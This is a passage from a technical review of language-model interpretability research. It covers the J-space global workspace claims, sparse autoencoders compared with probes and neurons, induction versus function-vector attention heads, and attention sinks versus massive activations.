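The idea has also led to a new prediction, which is one of Cronbach and Meehl's grounds for accepting a construct. If Claude reasons with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say if asked should change how it behaves when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to answer interruptions with reflections on ethical principles, then tested it without interruptions. On one benchmark, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 J-lens directions for words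 about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, but left the score of the model without this training at 0.25. On a second benchmark, ablation reversed only part of the improvement. Training on ethical text might make a model more honest even if it had no workspace, so it would be useful to compare these results with training on the same principles in another format.

Calling the J-space a "global workspace" is a stronger claim. The term comes from a theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In that theory, specialised processors compete to place information in a shared store with limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all of them. Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, who also contributed to the commentaries that Anthropic invited, led a 2023 survey that turns such theories into lists of "indicator properties". Researchers can then check a system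 for one property at a time instead of arguing over the label.

On such a list, the J-space does well on broadcast and limited capacity but poorly on architecture. Gurnee and colleagues have no evidence that the rest of Claude consists of separate specialised processors, and they say they do not claim to have found the theory's full architecture.

In their invited commentary, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who developed the theory's neural version with Jean-Pierre Changeux, call the finding an analogue of the global workspace and a landmark in consciousness research. They also list what is missing, including evidence that Claude has something similar to "ignition". In the brain, ignition is the sudden jump to a sustained, all-or-nothing response by which a stimulus enters the workspace.

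Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment that blends the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changes gradually with the proportions. From about 38 percent of the way through the layers, it switches abruptly from one country to the other. The part of the activation outside the J-space also switches, slightly later and less sharply, so the switch is not unique to the J-space.

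Capacity raised a similar problem, because twenty-five active vectors seemed like a lot compared with the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. A later analysis found that when Claude reads a list of unrelated words, only about six remain in the J-space across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this capacity is limited, but doubt that the limits work as they do in people. They consider the near absence of recurrent activity a key difference, because loops between brain areas sustain the human workspace, while information in Claude passes through each layer once per token.

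The name "workspace" matters because, on Dehaene and Naccache's view, information entering the workspace is the same thing as the system becoming conscious of it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and *J-Space*, a Hugging Face article that reproduces a small part of the work on an open model, concludes that the results don't show whether it does. Treating Claude's store and the brain's as one construct because both are called a workspace would be the jingle fallacy. The case for treating them as one has to rest on their individual properties, which match only in part.

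## Do sparse autoencoder features add anything to probes, neurons and random directions?

The J-lens finds directions by their effect on words, and a linear probe finds them from labeled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a long list of directions, called features or latents, from the activations alone, and researchers work out afterwards what each one might stand for. Since 2025 several groups have compared these features with simpler measures, and most of the results have been unfavorable to SAEs.

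### Learning a dictionary from activations

Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning that they fired on several unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Since few concepts are present in any one text, the overlaps cause little interference. If this is right, researchers need to recover these directions rather than study individual neurons.

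Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the usual design, which has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the activation, z is a list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The list is much longer than the activation. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, includes versions with 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features for activations of 3,584 numbers. The function σ sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero, and each row of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes. Training minimises

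loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, and λ sets the price of each.

Suppose an SAE's dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the sparsity penalty is λ for each direction used. The SAE can rebuild the activation (3, 3) from 3 units each of the first two directions, for a penalty of 2λ, or from about 4.2 units of the diagonal, for a penalty of λ, so training favours the diagonal. If the model stores "red" along one axis and "triangle" along the other, the SAE will tend to learn a feature for "red triangle", which the model may not represent as a unit. A sparse description of an activation therefore doesn't necessarily match how the model represents the information.

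Anthropic announced its first major SAE results in 2023 in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, which started from the problem that researchers know every arithmetic step in a network but not why those steps produce its behaviour. In 2024 the company reported millions of features in a Claude model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and clamping it to a high value made the model mention the bridge in nearly every answer.

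Some early work did include baselines. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a blog post, compared how easy it was to interpret learned features, neurons, random directions and principal components. Only the first 30 or so of 2,048 principal components were noticeably easier to interpret than neurons. The learned features had an advantage because a learned offset kept them inactive on text that matched only weakly, but they were still easier to interpret than neurons and random directions without it.

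SAEs did less well at reconstruction. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing one layer's activations with the output of a leading SAE usually made the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Researchers who steer with features avoid this damage by adding the reconstruction error, x − x̂, back in. This makes steering practical, but a successful steering experiment then provides little evidence about how much of the activation the features account for.

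### A new arrow in the quiver

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs add anything for someone who already has ordinary probes. Two of the researchers had helped build the SAE suite Gemma Scope, so the team was unlikely to be hostile to SAEs. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and fitted five standard methods to the activations of Gemma 2 9B. For the SAE probe, they ranked features by how much their average strength differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression.

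They call the comparison a "quiver of arrows". For each task, the practitioner picks whichever method does best on validation data and records its score on separate test data. The researchers then add the SAE probes to the choice and repeat the procedure:

gain = test AUROC (best of old methods and SAE probes) − test AUROC (best of old methods)

Like the ΔR² test, this measures the SAE's incremental validity over existing tools. It is slightly stricter because the practitioner chooses one method instead of combining them. An SAE probe that made at least as many mistakes as logistic regression would not raise the score, even if its mistakes were different.

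A feature is computed from the activation, so it can't contain information the activation lacks. It could still help when examples are scarce, because the probe has less to learn if the concept already has its own feature. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected little benefit from SAEs when data were plentiful, and found little. With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly, which can happen when a method does best on the validation data by luck and then does worse on the test data.

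To make probing harder, Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 percent, and flipped up to half the labels. None of these changes gave SAE probes a meaningful advantage on average. On eight tasks where the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression.

One feature, for example, detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. Its published description, "mentions of living rooms", was therefore too broad.

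Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, which Kantamneni and colleagues suggest may have been due to a weak baseline. In their tests, SAE probes that used only the last token beat ordinary last-token probes on 2.2 percent of tasks. SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text beat the same ordinary probes on 19.6 percent. That share dropped to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of its tokens, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

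Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in March 2025 on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes outperformed SAE probes, especially on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The team then made basic SAE research a lower priority.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

SAE features are also supposed to let researchers control a model, which a good probe may not do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both concept detection and control on two Gemma 2 models in *AxBench*. For each layer studied, they took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so in principle the SAE had a feature for every concept. The supervised methods got 144 labeled examples per concept. The simplest of these methods, difference of means, subtracts one average activation from another, as in the hesitation example.

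For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. The figures below are averages over four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
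| ReFT-r1 (trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labeled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |

Choosing the SAE feature with labeled examples instead of the published description raises its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Many concepts therefore had a usable feature, but under the wrong description. Even so, 0.917 is hardly better than counting words. The SAE feature closes about 3 percent of the gap between word counts and a perfect score, while difference of means closes about a third.

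How well a method detects a concept was also a poor predictor of how well it steers the model. The linear probe is among the best detectors and one of the worst ways to steer, and choosing the SAE feature that best detects a concept made steering slightly worse. Asking the model to mention the concept worked better than any intervention on its activations. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Difference of means doesn't have that advantage, and it also steered better than the SAE, though by a smaller margin.

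Jørgensen and Hansen thought that better labels would help, so they took theirs from the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users put on Stack Exchange posts. They matched each tag to features that fired often on posts with that tag and seldom on others. They dropped rare tags and features with little apparent influence on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs. On several forums, steering with these features scored about the same as LoRA did in AxBench, but still below prompting.

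The comparison with LoRA favors the SAE. AxBench's figure covers concepts that Wu and colleagues sampled from the whole list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the most promising pairs. Prompting also did better on the new, simpler labels, and LoRA might have too. The result shows that some SAE features steer well, which couldn't be seen from AxBench's averages. Someone who needs to steer a particular concept still can't count on finding a good feature for it.

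A smaller finding from the same study is more favourable to the features. Steering worked nearly as well when the two researchers chose features only by the posts they fired on, without filtering for influence on the output. A feature that fires on baseball and also makes the model write about baseball has passed separate tests of detection and steering, and the AxBench probes did not pass both.

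### Dictionaries that are partly random

Many SAE studies report how well the SAE reconstructs activations and how easily its features can be described, but don't test it on an outside task. To measure how easily a feature can be described, one language model writes a description from the texts that activate the feature most, and another uses the description to predict where else the feature is active.

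Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. These SAEs scored about as well on both measures as SAEs on trained networks, even though the random networks had learned nothing. This is probably because information about the words survives in a random network, as it did for probes on random copies of BERT. An SAE can then learn a feature that fires on "Tuesday", which is very easy to describe. The paper recommends also measuring how abstract the features are, since a random network should have few abstract ones.

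Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized part of the SAE instead. In three kinds of SAE, they held either the feature directions or the activation patterns to random values and trained the rest.

| Score | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
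| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If a partly random dictionary can score 0.87, a score of 0.90 is very weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own concepts. The trained features may still be better in some way that these scores don't measure.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested recovery directly, using artificial activations built from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. For example, if 80 of 1,000 features are common and strong enough to produce 71 percent of the variance, an SAE that finds only those 80 will explain 71 percent and miss the other 920.

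### Finding what nobody has labeled

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of these results and argue that the tasks test the wrong use of SAEs. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones. Every task in the quiver test came with labels, and a probe can't be trained to detect a concept that nobody has thought to label. Wu and colleagues similarly concede in *AxBench* that their supervised methods require the concepts in advance.

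Kantamneni and colleagues made two discoveries of this kind in their own data. In a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, one feature repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and the sentences it flagged often were ungrammatical. A panel of three language models later classified 25 percent of a sample of the labels as wrong. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a feature that separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

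The researchers then found both faults again with ordinary logistic regression, and concluded that SAEs had no special advantage. That conclusion is a little harsh, because by then they knew what to look for. The single SAE feature was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabeled sentences. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have made more mistakes than logistic regression on the correctly labeled ones.

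A fair test of discovery would hide the answers from the people searching. Suppose researchers plant 20 unusual behaviours in a model and give separate teams a week to find as many as they can. All the teams can read the model's outputs and use another language model. Some also get unsupervised tools such as clustering or principal components, some get an SAE, and some get both. If teams find 12 behaviours with the simpler tools, 12 with the SAE and 18 with both, the SAE reveals behaviours that the simpler tools miss. If teams with both still find only 12, the SAE duplicates the simpler tools. The researchers should also count false reports, because people searching a list of a million features can find something to suggest almost any behaviour.

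Teams should also repeat the search with an SAE trained from another random seed. Jørgensen and Hansen cite work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. A concept that turns up in only one of several SAEs may still be real, but it needs more evidence than one that turns up in all.

The experiment on artificial activations gives a rough discovery score of 7 to 9 percent, which is poor. Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so we can't tell whether discovering them would be easier or harder.

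### Are neurons readable after all?

Neurons would be an obvious baseline for comparing methods of discovery because they need no labels or training, but in 2023 they seemed hopeless for this purpose. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. About 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure used in a project he had started at OpenAI.

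Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks this was a mistake caused by poor tools and flawed early models. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he calls each sign a pole. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related ones. He acknowledges that the figure depends heavily on what counts as one job, particularly for weak activations. For example, one neuron that began by detecting "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". One could count these as three jobs because the spellings differ, or as one because each grew out of the last.

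His best argument against superposition comes from image models. If networks combine unrelated concepts when they lack the capacity to separate them, smaller networks should contain stranger mixtures. He trained versions of one network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had coarser concepts instead. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large network had several specialised ones.

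In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts language model sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks ("experts"). When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the selected experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones it affects, and sorted the results into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

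Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it. A judge given the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Replacing the neuron with a simulation based on its description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing it. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

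Results like these need a comparison with random directions. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that neurons in image models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons do. For sparsity, one can estimate the baseline without an experiment. A random direction mixes many neurons, so activations along it should roughly follow a bell curve. The largest 7.8 percent of values from a bell curve, by magnitude, account for only about 38 percent of the total squared size. Keeping those and deleting the rest would discard most of the signal, which would probably raise the loss by more than 2.9 percent. The sparsity therefore seems to be a property of the neurons themselves.

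The 95 percent figure is less impressive because random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "fires on chemistry" will separate chemistry from random text even if the neuron responds to only one kind of reaction. The simulation is the harder test because it requires the description to predict the neuron's behaviour on each token.

Shone and Dunlap argue that researchers have wrongly interpreted neurons by what activates them instead of by what they output. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" on both a question about a password-cracking tool, for John the Ripper, and a question about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems polysemantic if judged by the topics that activate it, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once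 about 1 percent of the time or less.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons and SAEs more directly in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and found that neurons in feed-forward blocks are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE features. This removes one of the main reasons for training an SAE, which was that researchers expected neuron circuits to be too large to study. A small circuit may still be hard to generalise from, since the neuron circuits described earlier varied so much between examples of one task.

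Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks, choosing them without training by reading what activates them and what they write. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, the kind of discovery that SAEs were supposed to be needed for.

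### Replies to the neuron results

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) is the closest thing to a published rebuttal. It repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing loss to rise by Goodfire's figure of 2.9 percent, and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
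|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

inneratom-ai also questions Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent, because Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. If that expert's neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons, but inneratom-ai has not yet checked this on the model Goodfire used.

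Most neurons may still have one main function, a claim inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But even if they do, that is of limited practical use, because nobody can read 286,000 neurons for every token, however clear each one is.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results may depend on the texts Goodfire used. The blogger would like to see gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, since interpretability is supposed to warn of unexpected behaviour. The post also proposes a simple check, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. That is a test of incremental validity, with the prompt as the baseline.

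Readable neurons wouldn't disprove superposition, because polysemanticity and superposition are different things. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two concepts, and one neuron computes A + B while the other computes A − B. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the two concepts fit in the layer without overlapping, so there is no superposition. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. The largest GPT-2 has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 in all, and they write to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 of their output directions can be at right angles to each other, so the residual stream would have to hold overlapping directions even if every neuron responded to only one concept.

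The evidence from older image models is also mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the main principal components of AlexNet, an early image classifier, explained more of its behaviour than its most important neurons did and were easier for people to interpret. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has the kind of flawed architecture he blames for the early results.

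### What is left for learned features?

The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so an SAE or something like it may still be the best way to list what the stream contains. SAEs can also give a shorter description. Gemma 3 27B needs 286,000 neurons per token, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers, while the SAE behind the "living room" feature uses about 114 features per token in its layer of Gemma 2 9B. These counts are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and different parts of the network, and the neuron description raises loss by 2.9 percent, while an SAE's reconstruction can raise it far more. A proper comparison would count the neurons and the features needed to reach the same loss.

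SAE features might also capture information in weak activations. The neuron descriptions from Tigges and colleagues work best when neurons fire strongly, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If an SAE feature captures a concept that many neurons each carry weakly, descriptions of single neurons would miss it. A researcher could look for such cases by predicting the model's output from the neuron descriptions, then checking whether adding the SAE features improves the prediction on new text. For concepts that already have labels, fairly consistent evidence suggests that SAE features are mostly a noisier measure of what a probe or a difference of means already captures.

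## Are differently named attention heads and activation spikes different things?

The architecture determines where an attention head begins and ends, but researchers disagree about what to call a head once they have found something it does. Several groups have named heads that help a model learn from examples in its prompt, and others have named the extremely large values that appear in certain activations. In both cases, the names overlap in what they refer to, and researchers have recently run experiments to distinguish them.

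### Two scores for attention heads

At each position, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and those before it, then brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head by a pattern of copying. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict B. The paper argues that such heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, meaning any learning from the prompt that doesn't change the model's parameters.

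Other researchers later described function-vector (FV) heads, which carry a compact representation of the task itself, such as "give the opposite". Adding that representation to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they showed each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. A head's induction score is the average weight it places, at each repeated token, on the token that came next the first time:

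induction score = average of a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

To find FV heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples ("hot: cold, tall: short, wet:"). They then shuffled the answers in the examples, put the recorded average back in place of the head's output, and measured how much the model's score for the correct answer y rose:

FV score = f(shuffled prompt, average output restored)[y] − f(shuffled prompt)[y]

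The induction score and the FV score differ both in method and in what they are supposed to measure, which Campbell and Fiske call the trait. The induction score measures only where a head attends, while the FV score measures the head's effect on the answer. A weak relation between the scores could come from this difference in method, so it would not by itself show that there are two kinds of head.

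Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 percent of heads by induction score with the top 2 percent by function-vector (FV) score. The two lists had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5 to 15 percent in the rest. This small overlap does not establish a clear separation, because the top 2 percent of 1,024 heads is only about 20 heads, and two unrelated scores would put 0.4 of a head on both lists on average. Percentiles are more informative. In most models, FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and induction heads ranked equally high on FV scores. The scores are therefore correlated, though the top-scoring heads on each are mostly different.

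### Removing one kind and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt compared the heads' effects by replacing the outputs of 1 to 20 percent of heads with their average values. They then measured accuracy with ten-example prompts on 19 tasks, none of which had been used to select the FV heads.

Removing FV heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, which in turn lowered it more than removing random heads. The overlap between the scores could explain the second result, so the researchers repeated the test, sparing the top 2 percent of FV heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now had about as little effect as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

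Part of this result follows from how FV heads are scored. The score measures how much a head helps a model answer from examples, so high-scoring heads should matter on new tasks of the same sort. The finding about induction heads is more informative because earlier work had presented them as the main mechanism.

The results changed when the outcome was token-loss difference, the model's loss (its prediction error) at the 50th token of a text minus its loss at the 500th. The difference is larger when a model gains more from a longer context. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the difference more than removing FV heads did, although this gap shrank with model size.

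*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablations on three models of about 3 billion parameters each: an ordinary model, one that had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one that ran some layers twice. All three showed the same crossed pattern, which looks like a double dissociation.

However, the subtraction exaggerates it. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. An ablation that adds 0.3 to both losses leaves the difference at 0.4, while one that adds 0.1 to only the later loss reduces it to 0.3. The second ablation then looks more harmful, even though it raises the loss less. Kapl and colleagues also plotted the rise in loss at each position after removing 9 percent of heads. In the ordinary model, removing FV heads did more harm than removing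 induction heads, even late in the text. Induction heads eventually mattered more only in the grown and looped models.

The two curves still have different shapes. The damage from removing FV heads levels off early in the text, while the damage from removing induction heads keeps growing, as expected if a longer text offers more to copy. This supports the view that FV heads and induction heads have different functions, but less strongly than the crossed pattern suggests.

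### One name for two outcomes

The 2022 paper measured in-context learning by token-loss difference, while most researchers use the term to mean learning a task from a few examples. Using one name for two different outcomes is a jingle fallacy, and it made studies appear both to agree and to conflict.

Later teams removed induction heads and saw accuracy on few-example tasks fall, which seemed to confirm the 2022 result with a second measure. Yin and Steinhardt's exclusions suggest that much of that fall came from heads that scored high as both induction heads and FV heads. FV heads then turned out to matter most for accuracy, which seemed to contradict the 2022 result, although that result concerned a different outcome. The earlier work had also focused on small models, where the two kinds of head differ less in importance.

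Induction heads can still be essential to a task that suits them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token no better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, separated the outcomes by training two one-billion-parameter models on the same text with different losses. One model's loss excluded every token that the model could have predicted by copying from an earlier repeated pair, or 31.7 percent of all tokens. By the end of training, this model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent below the ordinary model's. In a shorter run, excluding the same number of tokens at random hardly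 affected copying.

Yet the model that copied badly could still learn tasks that did not require copying the answer from the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". It averaged 19.5 percent over 34 such tasks, against 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. In some tasks, the right answer still appeared among the examples. When the researchers prevented this, the model that copied badly scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary model 15.1 percent.

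Token-loss difference gave the opposite impression because it worsened during training in the model that copied badly. On tokens that copying could not predict, the two models did not differ significantly. The measure therefore mostly tracks copying, so studies that rely on it will tend to find that copying heads matter.

In the same experiment, six of the ten heads with the highest induction scores in the altered model made the token they attended to *less* likely. This is a weakness in the score, since a head can evidently attend to the right place without copying from it.

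### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt tracked individual heads across eight training checkpoints in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as strong FV heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their FV scores rose. They found no head that changed from an FV head to an induction head, but FV heads appear so late that few could have.

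Yin and Steinhardt propose that induction is a simpler mechanism that a head learns first and gives up once it has learned a better one. Another possibility is that these heads perform both induction and the function-vector (FV) role, and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided. Against this second explanation, they point out that FV heads without high induction scores matter a great deal for accuracy.

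One proposed test is to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function vector (FV) heads still form. The experiment by Şahin and colleagues comes close to this. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads had an induction score above 80 percent, compared with one in the altered model. FV heads still formed in the altered model and mattered for the tasks, so having many induction heads form early is a common route to FV heads but not a necessary one. However, some weaker induction behavior survived and may have helped the FV heads form.

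Induction heads and FV heads are best seen as related things that need separate names, like sibling constructs in psychology. But the names describe roles, and a head's role can change over time.

Some of the newer names fit less well:

- **Concept induction heads.** Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or their meanings. Without the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. "Induction head" had been one name for two things.
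- **Symbolic induction heads.** *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this name to heads that continue abstract patterns. It also finds that their outputs can be thought of as function vectors, so this may be a second name for FV heads, or for some of them.
- **Function induction heads.** *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a task in which every sum in the examples is one too high. It finds nine heads that together add the extra 1, none of them on its list of FV heads. With lists this short, that is weak evidence of a difference in kind.
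- **Task-recognition heads.** *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates heads that identify which answers are possible from heads that learn which answer goes with which input. Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing the task-recognition heads. The names may overlap, but two different sets of heads could also produce similar damage.

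A head's role can change with the text. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that induction heads put most of their attention on the first token and do little on ordinary text, but begin routing information when a sequence repeats. A researcher who tested these heads only on ordinary text would have called them "sink heads".

### Three kinds of extreme

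An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head must attend to some token even when none is useful. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) measures sinks by the share of heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.3 over the first 64 positions.

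A massive activation is a single very large value in the residual stream. The usual cut-off, which *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses, is a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. These values occur in a few dimensions and at a few tokens, mainly the first token and punctuation.

An outlier dimension has extreme activations for most inputs, not just at a few tokens. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) rank the magnitudes of all activations in a layer over 50,000 text fragments. They count a dimension as an outlier if its median falls in the top 1 percent.

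Attention sinks and massive activations tend to occur at the same token, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how massive activations can help produce sinks. One or two early blocks write the huge values, and blocks near the end cancel them. In between, each attention block first rescales its input to a standard size. For example, the activations (3,000, 2, −1, 4) and (3,000, −3, 5, 1) have quite different last three entries, with a cosine of about −0.26, but the first entry is so large that rescaling turns both activations into almost exactly (2, 0, 0, 0). The attention heads therefore receive nearly the same vector whatever the token was, which makes it easy for them to direct unneeded attention there.

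### Spikes without sinks, and sinks without spikes

Sun and colleagues then trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the recipe at a time.

| Change | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Also normalize each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Replace normalization with a function that squashes each entry separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
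| Train only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |
| Let each activation control a gate on attention outputs | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |

Changing the normalization removes most of the spike but leaves the sinks. Training only on predictions with a long context removes most of the sinks but makes the spike 11 times larger. Each can therefore be reduced without reducing the other (a double dissociation), and neither change made the model worse at predicting text.

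The gate reduces both attention sinks and massive activations, and *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports the same reductions in a Pythia model. Someone who had tried only gates could reasonably have thought that the two were one phenomenon.

However, a model may develop a substitute for massive activations during retraining. The results show that a model can form sinks without massive activations, but an existing model may still depend on them. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* tested for this dependence in three trained models by holding the three most extreme dimensions at zero or at their median.

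| Model | Attention to first token before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 |

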